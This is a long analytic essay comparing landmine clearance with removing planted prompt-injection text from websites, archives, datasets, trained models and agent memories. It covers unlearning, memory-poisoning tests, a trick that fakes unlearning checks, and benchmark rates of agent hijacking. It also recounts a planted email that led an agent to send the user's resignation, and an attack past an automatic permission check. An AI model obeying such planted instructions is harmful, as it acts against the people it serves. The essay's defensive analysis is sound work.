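Quality checks come in two forms. Quality assurance means licensing the clearance organisation and watching how it works, while quality control means inspecting the finished land. Inspection seems the more convincing of the two, but Ekenberg, Fasth and Larsson (2018), in *Hazards and quality control in humanitarian demining*, conclude that checking samples of cleared land adds little confidence. A small example shows why. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a team left one mine in a field. An inspector searches a random tenth of the field, would certainly notice a mine there, and finds nothing. The chance that a mine remains is now

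$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98} \approx 1.8\%$$

The inspection has hardly changed it. For improvised devices too, GICHD recommends relying mainly on accreditation and good procedures.

When the work is done, the organisation hands over the land with a record of what it found and did, and where and when. The danger that remains after all reasonable effort is called residual risk. A state needs a permanent team to deal with anything found later, and under the 2021 note on reasonable effort, failing to plan for such a team means failing to meet the standard.

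If a missed mine injures someone, UNMAS makes the state ultimately responsible for the victim. The clearance organisation is in principle not liable if an investigation shows that it followed the agreed process. It may be liable if it was grossly negligent, deliberately broke the national standards or worked without accreditation.

GICHD's *Integrating Liability into Land Release Frameworks* shows that countries differ on when a demining organisation is liable for land it has cleared. In Jordan, liability ends when the government accepts the land, which gives officials a reason to hesitate before accepting it. Laos requires the organisation to clear the land again if an investigation finds that it fell short, and leaves compensation to other laws. Lebanon protects organisations that can document that they made all reasonable effort. Mozambique's 2002 standard leaves responsibility with the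 organisation, which gives deminers a reason to keep searching long after it is useful.

### What went wrong in Kosovo

In 1999 NATO aircraft dropped 1,392 cluster bombs on Kosovo, releasing more than 295,700 bomblets (Mine Action Review, *Clearing Cluster Munition Remnants 2026*, 2026). By December 2001 a clean-up under the UN had cleared 32.1 km² and destroyed more than 50,000 mines, bomblets and other munitions (Lisica and Maslen, *Unfinished Business*, 2016). In 2002 the UN claimed that the problems had been "virtually eliminated" (quoted in Mine Action Review, *Clearing the Mines 2021*, 2021). Norwegian People's Aid, which has worked in Kosovo since 1999, thinks the UN said this far too early.

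The UN programme had closed with 47 task files still open. In 2007 a survey by the HALO Trust, a clearance charity, identified 172 tasks. The authorities dropped 42 of them after reassessing them, but in 2009 HALO was still finding explosives in areas that the authorities didn't consider dangerous. At the end of 2025, Kosovo had 6.11 km² of land with known or suspected cluster munitions.

GICHD's 2008 handbook attributes part of this to surface clearance, in which teams remove only the munitions they can see. This is sensible in an emergency because it quickly removes the most immediate danger. But local people then tend to believe the land is safe and go back to work on it, and officials may give the deeper search a low priority or cancel it. In Kosovo, many surface clearance tasks left dangerous areas poorly recorded and without local markings, in some cases for years.

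Surface clearance can't account for everything that remained. The four northern municipalities, for instance, weren't properly surveyed until 2014 and 2015. Even so, GICHD's three conditions for quick clearance are easy to meet: recording how far the work went, telling residents what may still be there, and planning any deeper search as soon as possible.

Kosovo has also had to define depth more carefully. In 2024 it raised the required depth from 50 cm to 56 cm, because its detectors can find a bomblet whose top is 50 cm down and whose bottom is at 56 cm.

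Checking a web page in a browser is the equivalent of surface clearance. The hypothetical office supplier could delete the line about blue pens from its price list, look at the page, see nothing wrong and tell its customers the problem is over. But the line could still be in the page's structured data, in a template, and in every copy made before the deletion.

### One line in six places

Suppose the line about pens was on the price list for a year before the supplier found it. By then it could have reached six kinds of places.

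| Place | Who can remove the line | Method | How to check | What may be lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live page | The supplier | Delete it from the page and the template | Fetch the full source again after the site's next rebuild | Evidence of who planted it |
| Search cache | The search engine | Ask the engine to revisit the corrected page | Look at the stored text or preview, if the engine shows one | Very little |
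| Web archive | The archive | Withdraw the saved copy or block automated visitors from it | Request each version saved during that year | Public access to part of the historical record |
| Crawl dataset | The maintainers, and everyone who downloaded it | Omit the page from new releases and publish a list of records to skip | Search the file that held it | The ability to repeat old research, if the old files change |
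| Trained model | The developer | Retrain without the line, or adjust the model | Compare it with a model that never saw the line | A great deal of money, and perhaps some of the model's other abilities |
| Agent memory | The firm that runs the agent | Delete the note and anything derived from it | Inspect the stored notes, then test the agent in new sessions | Useful notes, if the firm deletes everything |

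The supplier should delete the line from the live page first, since search engines and archives might otherwise collect it again. Before deleting it, the supplier should save a dated copy of the page's full source for anyone who later investigates the contractor.

A promise from an archive or search engine isn't enough to show that it has removed the text, according to *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to remove information from language models and the systems around them. The survey also recommends listing as untested any known copies that nobody can inspect, and disclosing separately that unknown copies may exist. For the line about pens, every private download of the crawl dataset falls into one of these two groups.

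### Removing the line from a trained model

Removing the influence of particular training data from a model is called machine unlearning. Its ideal result is a model that behaves as if it had never seen the data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define this precisely. Let $\Theta'$ be the model after the developer has adjusted it, and $\Theta_R$ a model trained from scratch on everything except the text to be forgotten. Training involves chance, so the definition compares the distributions $\mathcal{L}$ of possible models:

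$$\operatorname{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\ \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \leq \tau$$

Here $\operatorname{Dist}$ is a chosen measure of how far apart the two distributions are, and $\tau$ is the largest difference that counts as success. If the distributions are identical, the unlearning is exact.

The obvious way to meet the definition is to train $\Theta_R$ and use it, but one training run for a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026). *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a method that divides the training data into parts and keeps intermediate versions of the model, but reports that the method has too much overhead to be practical for large language models.

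Methods that take less computation adjust the finished model. Yoon and colleagues argue that many of these methods only stop the model from giving certain answers, and that developers should call this suppression. Rephrasing a question, asking it in another language or training the model a little more can bring back the supposedly forgotten material. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that someone can recover the targeted information from the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, without access to its internal workings.

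Removal is awkward to check because the definition compares the adjusted model with a retrained one, and the developer was trying to avoid paying for retraining. Tests based only on a model's answers are also easy to cheat. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) describes an attack that makes a model's answers look right without real unlearning, and it succeeded about 97% of the time. The paper's alternative test compares the model's internal activity before and after the supposed removal, and it rejected more than 99% of the fakes. An outsider such as the supplier would need the developer's cooperation to run this test.

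None of this is worth attempting for the line about pens, which is one sentence among billions of pages. A $100 million retraining run would cost as much as ten million unwanted boxes of pens. The reasonable step is to keep the line out of the next training set.

That doesn't make the existing model clear, any more than a minefield is clear because few people visit it. The supplier should leave models out of its declaration. A developer that found thousands of planted pages containing the same false claim would have a much stronger reason to act, because the finished model might repeat the claim as fact.

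### Cleaning an agent's memory

Deleting a note from an agent's memory takes seconds, but the firm has to recognise it first. The agent may have saved the line about pens as "the office prefers blue pens", which looks like any other preference.

In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested how well a memory system can reject false notes of this kind. The results were poor, and they are more credible because Karunanidhi works for the company that makes the system. The test used 120 questions about long chat histories. For each question, a language model wrote three short exchanges that stated a wrong answer in ordinary language. In one case, the user had 20 Spotify playlists and the false memory gave the number as 15.

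These 360 false memories made up only 1.2% of the stored material, but the share of questions the agent answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%. The system screened everything before storing it and rejected none of the 360, though the same screening had caught 83% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test. Karunanidhi argues that better screening of the text alone wouldn't help, because a false statement about playlists reads exactly like a true one, and a filter would already need to have the correct answer to tell them apart.

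The system's other defence gave lower scores to memories from untrusted sources, such as web pages. When it looked up an answer, it ranked memories by adding points for similarity to the question and points for a trusted source. With weights of $w_s$ for similarity and $w_t$ for trust, and a gap of 0.7 between the trust ratings of the two kinds of source, a genuine memory stayed ahead only if the false one's advantage in similarity was less than

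$$\frac{0.7 \times w_t}{w_s}$$

At the system's original settings ($w_t = 0.15$, $w_s = 0.60$), this was 0.175. The false memories had an advantage of 0.32 because they reused the wording of the questions, so the defence made no measurable difference.

Raising the weight on trust increased the limit to 0.544 and brought accuracy back up to 47.5%, but it also excluded good information. In a test with no false memories, where the true answers came from untrusted sources, the agent found none of them and its accuracy fell from 86% to 4%. Karunanidhi suggests capping the share of retrieved material that comes from untrusted sources, but hasn't tested this.

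Karunanidhi had recorded an identifier for every false memory, so the memory store could be returned to exactly its original state when the experiment ended. An attacker won't supply a list like that, but a firm's software can record where each note came from. The firm could then find every note the agent made after reading the supplier's price list, however it was worded.

These records can also mislead. In work discussed by Karunanidhi, Louck argues that an attacker can hide an untrusted origin by getting the agent to summarise the material itself. The software therefore has to attach the original source to the summary. Without such records, the firm can either read every note by hand or restore a backup from before the agent visited the page, which loses everything useful the agent has learned since. The firm should then test the agent again after later updates, because an old backup or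 a synchronised copy can put the note back.

### A definition of "clear" for text

Declaring a place clear of an instruction requires stated limits, as it does when clearing land. A named set of places is clear of a named instruction on a given date if someone has searched them, through stated layers and for stated forms of the instruction, removed or disabled every copy found, and then searched again by a different method and found nothing. The declaration must also list what nobody checked.

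The places correspond to the area of a minefield and the layers to its depth. The forms correspond to the minimum size of object that deminers must find, which national standards should also set. Naming the instruction matters because a site without the line about pens may still contain something else, just as land free of mines may still contain shells.

The January 2027 sale of the supplier's website to a competitor is a good test because the line survived in the offline template for the Christmas catalogue. With one more search after the deletion, the competitor could have declared the following.

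| Part of the declaration | Equivalent on land | Entry on the day of the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Area | All published pages; offline templates and backups not checked |
| Layers | Depth | Full source of each page; text inside images not checked |
| Forms | Minimum size of object | The line itself and any other sentence telling AI systems to add pens |
| Second search | Quality control | All published pages again, using a trained detector in place of a phrase list |
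| Known copies elsewhere | Residual contamination | Archived versions of the price list; possibly the memories of the agents that ordered pens |

The words "offline templates and backups not checked" would have given the staff a reason to search the catalogue before publishing it in December. Without them, "we cleaned the site in January" seems sufficient, just as surface clearance seemed sufficient in Kosovo.

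The second search can cover everything, because software can cheaply reread a whole website. It needs a different method from the first, because a list of phrases that missed some wording once will miss it again. Running test agents on the site would be a poor substitute. If an instruction succeeds 0.6% of the time, a tester would need about 500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

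The definition is weakest on the forms an instruction can take. If the buyer's firm searched its agent's memory for sentences telling AI systems to add pens, it could truthfully declare the memory clear even though the note "the office prefers blue pens" was still there. A declaration about memory should therefore cover every note that came from the contaminated page, whatever the note contains.

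A declaration also helps to settle who is responsible for an instruction found later. The Lebanese approach seems the fairest for text. If the competitor searched as it declared and kept the records, it should delete the instruction but owe no damages for missing it. It should pay damages if it declared a search it never made. An instruction found in a place marked "not checked" doesn't show that the search was careless, but the competitor still has to remove it and can't use the declaration to excuse publishing that material unchecked.

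### Disabling the text without deleting it

Bomb disposal includes making a device safe as well as destroying it. The equivalent for text is to leave the page unchanged and remove hidden passages from the version an agent receives. This works on copies that the supplier can't delete, and it can be undone if the software removes something harmless by mistake.

The software must find and remove the hidden words before it discards the code that hides them, or it may make the instruction more effective. Reducing a page to plain text removes the signs that a line was hidden, which may be why models in the summarising trials followed planted lines more often in that format.

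Stripping hidden text also removes content that legitimate visitors use. Some sites include invisible descriptions of buttons and pictures for blind people's screen readers, and agents can use these too. Stripping doesn't remove the minority of planted instructions that are visible.

Stripping the instructions from a page counts as clearance only if it protects every automated visitor. The supplier's server or an archive can do this, but the firm's own software protects only the firm's agents, much as a deminer's visor protects only the deminer. The declaration should list a stripped line as disabled, because it will work again if someone switches the filter off. On a live page that the supplier controls, deletion is simpler and lasts longer.

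### What deletion destroys

Archivists and researchers have good reasons to object to deletion. In the sale, archived copies linked the line to the contractor, and that evidence would have been lost if the archive had deleted them. Khodayari and colleagues also needed old copies to estimate how long instructions last, and nobody could repeat their count if Common Crawl rewrote its October 2025 collection.

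People cite archived pages because they expect them to match what was once online. If an archive quietly edits a page for safety, readers have reason to doubt its other pages. A company could also exploit the procedure by reporting a planted instruction on a page it finds embarrassing, or by planting one there itself before the archive saves the page.

Deminers destroy mines and still keep a good historical record, because they write down each mine's type, position, depth and condition. This method is less helpful for text, because an exact copy of an instruction can work as well as the original, and a description that leaves out the wording may be too vague for research.

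An archive can protect agents without destroying anything. It can keep the original file unchanged and let people view it, while giving automated visitors a copy with a notice in place of the planted passage. Researchers who need the original in bulk could apply for it. Because the archive would remove only the passage, a company couldn't use a planted line to make the rest of an embarrassing page disappear. Dataset maintainers can leave old releases as they are and publish a list of records that agents should skip.

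This still has drawbacks. Somebody has to decide which researchers get access, and independent researchers may find it harder to get than those at universities. A small archive may not have the money to maintain two versions, and some agents will pretend to be people. If an instruction costs someone only $10 when it works, an archive that can't afford the filter should keep the page and add a warning to its own record of it. Withdrawing the page from public view makes sense only for text that could do serious damage, such as an instruction that reliably gets agents to send money, and the archive should still store the original.

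## Paying for clearance and keeping states to their duties

In 2025 governments and donors spent about 5% more on mine action (clearance, warnings and help for victims) than the year before, but deminers cleared about 7% less land. The treaties are a good model for planted text only if states carry out their duties, and many do so late or only in part.

### The duty to help

Article 8 of the United Nations' Protocol V requires every party "in a position to do so" to help with clearance, risk education and the care of victims, and to contribute to UN trust funds. A state that needs help can ask the UN Secretary-General, who must pass the request on to all the parties. If the UN has the resources, the Secretary-General may also assess the situation and recommend what help to give. Article 7 extends the duty to help to old remnants.

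Each state decides for itself whether it is in a position to help. Sanders, who chaired the negotiations, wrote in 2004 that parties are encouraged to help with old remnants but not required to. That is hard to reconcile with the text, which uses "shall", but it fairly describes how much a reluctant state has to do. Sanders also thought the protocol's many qualifiers left "ample room for ducking obligations".

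Article 11, on compliance, requires states to give their armed forces suitable instructions and training, and to consult each other about any problems. There are no inspections or penalties, so if one state refuses to hand over its firing records, the other can do little more than ask for consultations.

The Mine Ban Convention is stricter, since its members can vote to send a fact-finding mission, but states can miss even its firm deadlines without much consequence. Greece should have destroyed its stockpile of anti-personnel mines by March 2008 and Ukraine by June 2010, and UNODA (2025) lists both as still in breach. Greece began sending its mines to Croatia for destruction in 2024, but the work stopped the next year, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). Most members did better, and ninety-four states have destroyed their stockpiles, a total of more than 55 million mines,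 though no one could force them to.

### How much land deminers clear

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mined land cleared | 175.39 km² | 162.88 km² |
| Anti-personnel mines destroyed | 131,190 | 115,453 |
| People killed or injured by mines and explosive remnants | 6,279 | 6,929 |
| Total funding | $1.07 billion | About $1.1 billion |

The first two rows come from Mine Action Review's annual surveys, as summarised in MAG's *2025 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2025) and *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). The other two come from the Landmine Monitor. Its latest edition also has a much larger figure for clearance in 2025, which Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reports as 388.3 km² in 22 member states, 18% less than in 2024.

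The larger figure probably includes land that surveyors released without clearing it. An 18% fall implies a 2024 total of about 474 km², but the Landmine Monitor's previous edition reported that only about 223 km² was released that year by methods other than non-technical survey. Both counts nevertheless fell in 2025.

MAG reports that Cambodia, Croatia and Iraq accounted for 81% of the land cleared in 2025. Croatia has since finished its clearance after almost 30 years, so the world total will probably fall again unless other countries speed up.

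The Mine Ban Convention's members had hoped to finish clearing mines everywhere by 2025. Oman finished that year, the first member to do so since 2020. Katrin Atkins, a researcher for the Monitor, told UN News (2025) that 2030 seemed to have replaced 2025 as the target. Of the 32 members that still had clearance deadlines, 26 had been working towards completion for at least 20 years, twice the time the treaty originally allows.

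States that need more time do at least tend to ask for it. The clearance committee of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2025) expected 14 states to request extensions in 2025, and six had not done so by the end of May. Four of the six had sent requests by October and Senegal sent one in November, while Mali promised one by March 2026. Of the 13 requests received by October, only Argentina's lacked a multi-year work plan, presumably because its mined area is the Falkland Islands, which the British have already cleared.

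The casualty figures are weaker evidence against the treaties than they look, because about half of the casualties in 2025 were in Myanmar and Syria, which have never joined the Mine Ban Convention. Syria's increase of 587 also accounts for most of the worldwide increase of 650.

### Who pays for it

Affected countries paid $306 million of the 2024 total. Foreign donors gave $761 million, with 62% of that coming from the five largest. The United States gave the most, although Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) reports that its contribution had fallen by more than a third since 2023. In 2025 the United States froze its funding across the whole sector.

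Total funding rose, but donors prefer some countries to others. Ukraine received a third of all international funding in 2024, while Chad, Guinea-Bissau, Mauritania and Niger received little or nothing. Of the 12 members of the Mine Ban Convention with less than 5 km² of mined land left, only seven received money for clearance. A modest grant might finish the job in these countries, but small minefields in peaceful countries attract little attention.

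The UN's trust fund for mine action could in theory correct this, but its income has fallen too. Contributions dropped from $125 million to $46 million in the seven years up to 2025, according to a report to the UN Human Rights Council that YubaNet (2026) describes. Protocol V requires parties that can afford it to contribute to such funds, but this duty has not produced a steady income.

In 2025 a working group led by Norway began studying a separate voluntary fund to help members of the Mine Ban Convention meet their clearance duties. MAG's *Clearing the Mines 2024* (2024) reports that clearance organisations support such a fund for states that struggle to attract donors, as long as it doesn't take money from existing commitments. That condition is sensible but hard to enforce, because a donor can give to the new fund and quietly give less elsewhere.

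### When the country that dropped the bombs pays

The United States has paid to clear some of the unexploded bombs it dropped on Southeast Asia during the Vietnam War. On a visit to Laos in September 2016, President Barack Obama promised $90 million over three years for clearance there. He said the United States had "a moral obligation" to help Laos heal, but did not claim that any law required the payment.

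Protocol V would not have required much more, because a former user of bombs this old has only the same general duty to help as any other party.

Money given for moral reasons can stop when a new government has other priorities. ABC News' *Donor fatigue guts demining in Asia, as active conflicts draw away funding* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump's 90-day freeze on foreign aid in 2025 and the closure of the US Agency for International Development worsened existing shortages, although American support for demining in Cambodia has since restarted. Even a few months' interruption matters, because mines and unexploded bombs have killed about 90,000 people in Cambodia, Laos and Vietnam since the wars there ended.

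A legal duty to pay protects clearance from a change of government better than voluntary funding does. Japan pays to destroy the chemical weapons its army abandoned in China because the Chemical Weapons Convention requires it to. The work has been slow, and Japan missed the original 2007 deadline, but the duty still binds each new government.

The equivalent for planted text would be a contract. A software supplier whose default setting put an instruction on a thousand sites might promise to help clean them up, then drop the promise when its budget shrinks. Customers could avoid this by writing the duty to help into the licence before they install the software.

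### Who has joined and who has left

Moyes (2020), in *Why won't the UK protect civilians from unexploded bombs?*, pointed out that the UK was the only permanent member of the UN Security Council outside Protocol V. A British minister had said in 2006 that the UK aimed to ratify by that November. In 2017 Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, said the government was still assessing the implications. The government laid the United Nations text before Parliament only in November 2023, when the protocol was 20 years old, with a note that the UK had not ratified it. Laying a treaty before Parliament is normally the last domestic step before ratification. Lebanon waited nearly three years for strike data from Israel, which has not joined the protocol either.

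The United States, Russia and China belong to Protocol V but not to the Mine Ban Convention, which would require them to give up a weapon. Protocol V required much less of them; according to a sidebar in Sanders's article, a US official said in 2004 that American practice already conformed to the protocol's terms. A code of conduct for planted text would face the same trade-off between participation and strictness, since large platforms would sign most readily if it required only what they already do.

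Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the Mine Ban Convention, citing the threat from Russia. Their withdrawals, the first in the treaty's history, took effect between late 2025 and early 2026. Teknisk Ukeblad reports, citing Norwegian People's Aid, that Poland plans to buy nearly 15 million mines and that Finland has announced plans to make a million from 2028. Poland's planned purchase alone would equal more than a quarter of the stockpiled mines that members have destroyed.

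In March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people that year, more than three times as many as in 2024, according to MAG's *New reports deadly legacy of cluster munitions* (2026). 2025 was also the best year so far for clearing them.

Lebanon joined the Mine Ban Convention during an armed conflict, so fear of war doesn't always push states to leave. But the five states that left did so when they thought they might need mines, which is when a ban matters most. A site owner who has signed a pledge against hidden instructions may likewise drop it once scrapers become a serious problem. A hosting company's terms of service would be harder to escape, because the owner would have to move the website.

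### What one sweep of the web might cost

Clearing planted text from public web pages would cost far less than clearing mines. The illustrative budget below uses the counts from Khodayari and colleagues' search and assumes that everyone's time costs $60 an hour and that each task takes the time shown.

| Task | Quantity | Assumed time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether each match is a real instruction | 31,206 matches | 1 minute each | $31,206 |
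| Read each confirmed page, find its owner and send a notice | 11,722 pages | 10 minutes each | $117,220 |
| Delete the text and check the site again | 2,042 sites | 1 hour each | $122,520 |
| Total | | | $270,946 |

Four sweeps a year would cost about $1.1 million, roughly a thousandth of what the world spends on mine action. Even if the search missed 99 out of every 100 instructions, making every row of the budget a hundred times larger, one sweep would cost $27 million. The budget leaves out computing costs. It also leaves out email, private documents and agents' memories. Checking these would probably cost far more in total, but their owners would have to search them anyway.

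Some lines may not be worth removing, even though the total cost is low. Removal costs about $133 per site on average. If the line about blue pens works on 0.6% of the agents that read it and costs a firm $10 each time, the average loss is six cents per reading, so removing it pays for itself after about 2,200 readings. That takes around seven months on a page that ten agents read each day. On a page that one agent reads each week, it would take more than 40 years, and the page will almost certainly be gone by then.

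The largest expense in the table is the site owners' work, which they would normally pay for themselves. Nobody has much reason to pay for a search of everyone else's websites, so an outside fund would mainly have to cover the shared search and the notices. These would cost about $150,000 a sweep, or $600,000 a year.

### A levy on AI developers

There is a case for making developers pay even though they didn't plant the text, because their products make an otherwise harmless sentence harmful and they can reduce the damage by making their models harder to fool. American pollution law offers a precedent. The Superfund trust fund, which Congress financed largely with taxes on oil and chemicals, helped clean up sites where nobody could make the polluter pay. Congress let those taxes lapse at the end of 1995 and restored them only in 2021 and 2022.

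Whether the levy gives developers a reason to improve their models depends on how it is divided. Suppose two developers have to raise the $600,000, and their agents read the same number of pages. One developer's model follows planted instructions 0.6% of the time, the rate for closed models in the summarising trials, and the other's does so 4.2% of the time, the rate for small models. If they split the bill by pages read, each pays $300,000 and neither saves anything by improving its model. If they split it by the number of planted instructions their models follow, the developer with the 0.6% rate pays $75,000 and the other pays $525,000.

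The second version is better, but developers would train their models to pass whatever test was used to set the rates. The levy would also miss many of the models that are easiest to fool. Anyone can download a small open model and run it without telling the developer, who may be a university or a volunteer with no revenue to tax. The levy would then fall mostly on companies whose models are already among the hardest to fool.

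### A voluntary fund or public money

A voluntary fund would be the quickest to set up, and one large company or foundation could pay the $600,000 a year. But the fund would end if its only donor lost interest. Mine action already has this problem, even with five large donors.

Donors would probably also prefer to fund the clearance of dramatic attacks. A page that tries to make agents send $5,000 is easier to publicize than an old instruction in a volunteer's code repository. The fund could correct for this by setting aside part of its money for places where no owner pays for clearance, much as the proposed mine fund would help states that donors overlook. It should also hold a year's costs in reserve before it starts.

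Public money is steadier, and it suits the shared search because everyone benefits from the results, whether or not they paid. But if a government also pays for deletion, site owners have less reason to look after their own pages. The Dutch fund for wartime bombs had a similar problem when municipalities' claims included companies' costs. A government could pay for the search and the notices, leave deletion to owners who can afford it, and help only public archives and abandoned projects with deletion.

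Governments may also hesitate to pay to protect agents in other countries. Under the mine treaties, a donor can see which country's fields its money cleared. A search of the public web protects everybody's agents, so each government has a reason to wait for another to pay.

### Rewards for finders

Many software companies already pay outsiders who report security flaws. A similar reward for reporting adversarial instructions could attract people who know parts of the web that a phrase search misses, and the fund would pay only when they find something.

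Finders paid per page also have an incentive to plant instructions and then report them. Laying a mine is dangerous and costs money, but someone could post comments on a thousand pages in an evening and, at $50 per page, collect $50,000. Even honest finders would favor instructions that are repeated across many pages, because the site with one wording on 540 pages would earn them $27,000 for a single discovery.

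Two rules would remove most of this incentive. The fund could pay once per site, cutting the maximum bill for the sites in Khodayari and colleagues' data from $586,100 to $102,100. It could also pay only for text archived before it announced the reward. Many of the instructions in that data were more than a year old, so the fund would still pay for much of the text. The second rule would exclude recent text and pages that no archive saved, which the regular search would have to find.

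Rewards also work only if someone acts on the reports. Paying finders would not have made GitHub's maintainers delete the attacks that Nakibly and Babo found still in place. Publishing a yearly count of the known instructions still on each platform, without their wording, might help more. The Landmine Monitor does this kind of work for mines. Campaigners, not governments, publish it, and it names the states that miss their deadlines. This makes Greece's delay in destroying its stockpile hard to hide, though it can't force Greece to act.

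## Where the comparison fails

A landmine can injure anyone who steps on it, but the line about blue pens on the hypothetical office supplier's website affects only an AI agent that obeys it. Although nobody can make farmers immune to mines, developers can make agents less likely to follow planted text. This protects agents on every page, including pages nobody has searched.

### Changing the reader instead of the text

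In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic analysis of AI agents, similarly suggests that responsibility for each risk should fall on the party best able to prevent, monitor or control it.

Developers are often better placed than site owners to reduce the harm from planted text. In Anthropic's tests of a browser agent using its model Claude Opus 4.8, attacks hijacked the agent in 31.5% of attempts without added safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged*. Site owners could match that reduction only by removing about 98% of the hostile text that agents encounter. The maintainers of attacked projects on GitHub had removed almost none.

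Firms that run agents can also protect themselves cheaply. The firm that wanted printer paper could have an ordinary program compare each order with the employee's request and block any that don't match. If the program takes an hour to write at $60 an hour, it costs less than half the $133 needed to clean one average site, and it works on every site.

But each firm would have to write its own. Once about 4,500 firms had done so, their combined spending would exceed the $270,946 estimated for one sweep of all the known sites. It is therefore cheaper for developers to build the general protections once. Firms should concentrate on specifying what the agent may buy, which only they can do.

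David C also recommends safeguards that don't depend on a language model and limit what the agent can do. One rule in the same post is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the material it is reading. The supplier can't spend the firm's money, so an agent reading the supplier's page couldn't either. A person or a separate program would have to place the order, which is safer but makes the agent less convenient.

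In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested safeguards of this kind on OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, using a real computer with test accounts for email, chat and cryptocurrency. They added a filter for incoming text and a check on each action before the agent carried it out. With GPT-5.3-Codex as the agent's model, the two safeguards together stopped every attack that would otherwise have succeeded and interrupted nine of 899 actions in ordinary work. They designed the defence for their own set of attacks and warn against treating it as general protection. Still, a check on actions doesn't have to recognise an attack's wording, so it should handle new wording better than a filter does.

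The argument from cheapest avoidance supports moving some of the work from innocent site owners to developers and operators, but it doesn't release whoever planted the text. The marketing contractor could have prevented the whole problem at no cost by not writing the line, and a burglar is still liable even if the householder could have bought a better lock.

A better model also protects only the agents that use it. Suppose that 90% of the agents reading a page use closed models, which follow planted text 0.6% of the time, and 10% use small models, which follow it 4.2% of the time. The small models' share of the damage is

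$$\frac{0.10 \times 4.2}{0.10 \times 4.2 + 0.90 \times 0.6} \approx 44\%$$

That damage would continue even if every closed model became immune, because some people will keep running old models for years. Deleting the text is the only measure that protects them without requiring them to do anything.

### How well the strongest models resist

Newer models resist adversarial instructions much better than those of a year ago. The figures below also draw on The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026).

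| Model and test | Successful attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Five models from early 2026 running OpenClaw, 169 attacks | 10.7% to 29.6% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser, with safeguards | 0.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5 in a browser, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5, security firm Gray Swan's test, after 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, instructions in outside content | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
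| GPT-6 Sol, instructions in outside content | 2.87% | Cross |

The tests differ too much to rank the companies. OpenAI's models still resist attacks typed directly to them far better than attacks placed in outside content, which is where persistent instructions sit. GPT-6 Sol resists 99.99% of the direct attacks.

The number of attempts also matters. In an earlier Gray Swan test, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts had been independent, the 100-attempt figure would have been about 99%, so some targets must have been much harder to fool than others.

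A live attacker can reword an instruction after each failure, but a forgotten one keeps the same wording however many agents read it. The success rate for a single attempt is therefore the better guide to its danger. The instruction should also become less dangerous as developers train their models on known attacks.

An agent can also score well on a security test and still have a serious weakness. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in a mode where an automatic check replaces most requests for the user's permission. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful attacks. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for this agent, and it worked about 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample.

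Chance can't explain the difference. If the 720 runs were independent, a result of zero would suggest a true rate below about 0.4%, but only for attacks like those in the test, and Rehberger's was a different kind. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* likewise reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a reason to look hard for failures because it sells AI security services, but a useful tester should look hard for them anyway.

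### Why developers may never finish

David C wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated", and that an organisation that can't tolerate the remaining risk may have to avoid using a language model for the task. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) called the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams on people. OpenAI had trained an AI system to attack its browser agent. In one demonstration, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the out-of-office reply the user had asked for.

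*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives a reason to expect that no fixed rule will be enough. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. The agent should pay if the claim is true and refuse if it is false, but the email reads the same in both cases. A rule that accepts such claims lets in some attacks, and a rule that rejects them blocks some legitimate requests.

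The test used pairs of emails that differed in one clause, which either claimed that the assistant had permission to reply or made no such claim. Two detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the two kinds apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the user had asked only for a summary, an ordinary model wrongly replied to 54% of the emails that claimed permission, and a version trained to resist prompt injection replied to 88%. Repeatedly adjusting the claimed circumstances raised the success rate of attacks on another email assistant from under 1% to 96.7%.

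The argument is informal and applies to an agent that has to decide without checking. An agent that can ask the head of department doesn't face the same choice, though asking will slow it down. The argument also doesn't show that errors must be frequent.

False claims of approval are an even bigger problem for clearance. A site owner can delete a line that orders agents to buy pens, but can't delete every sentence that mentions an approval, because most of them are true. Only someone who knows what the firm has approved can catch a false one. The operator's check on payments may therefore be the only defence that works against the most carefully written attacks.

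### Who answers for an agent that obeys

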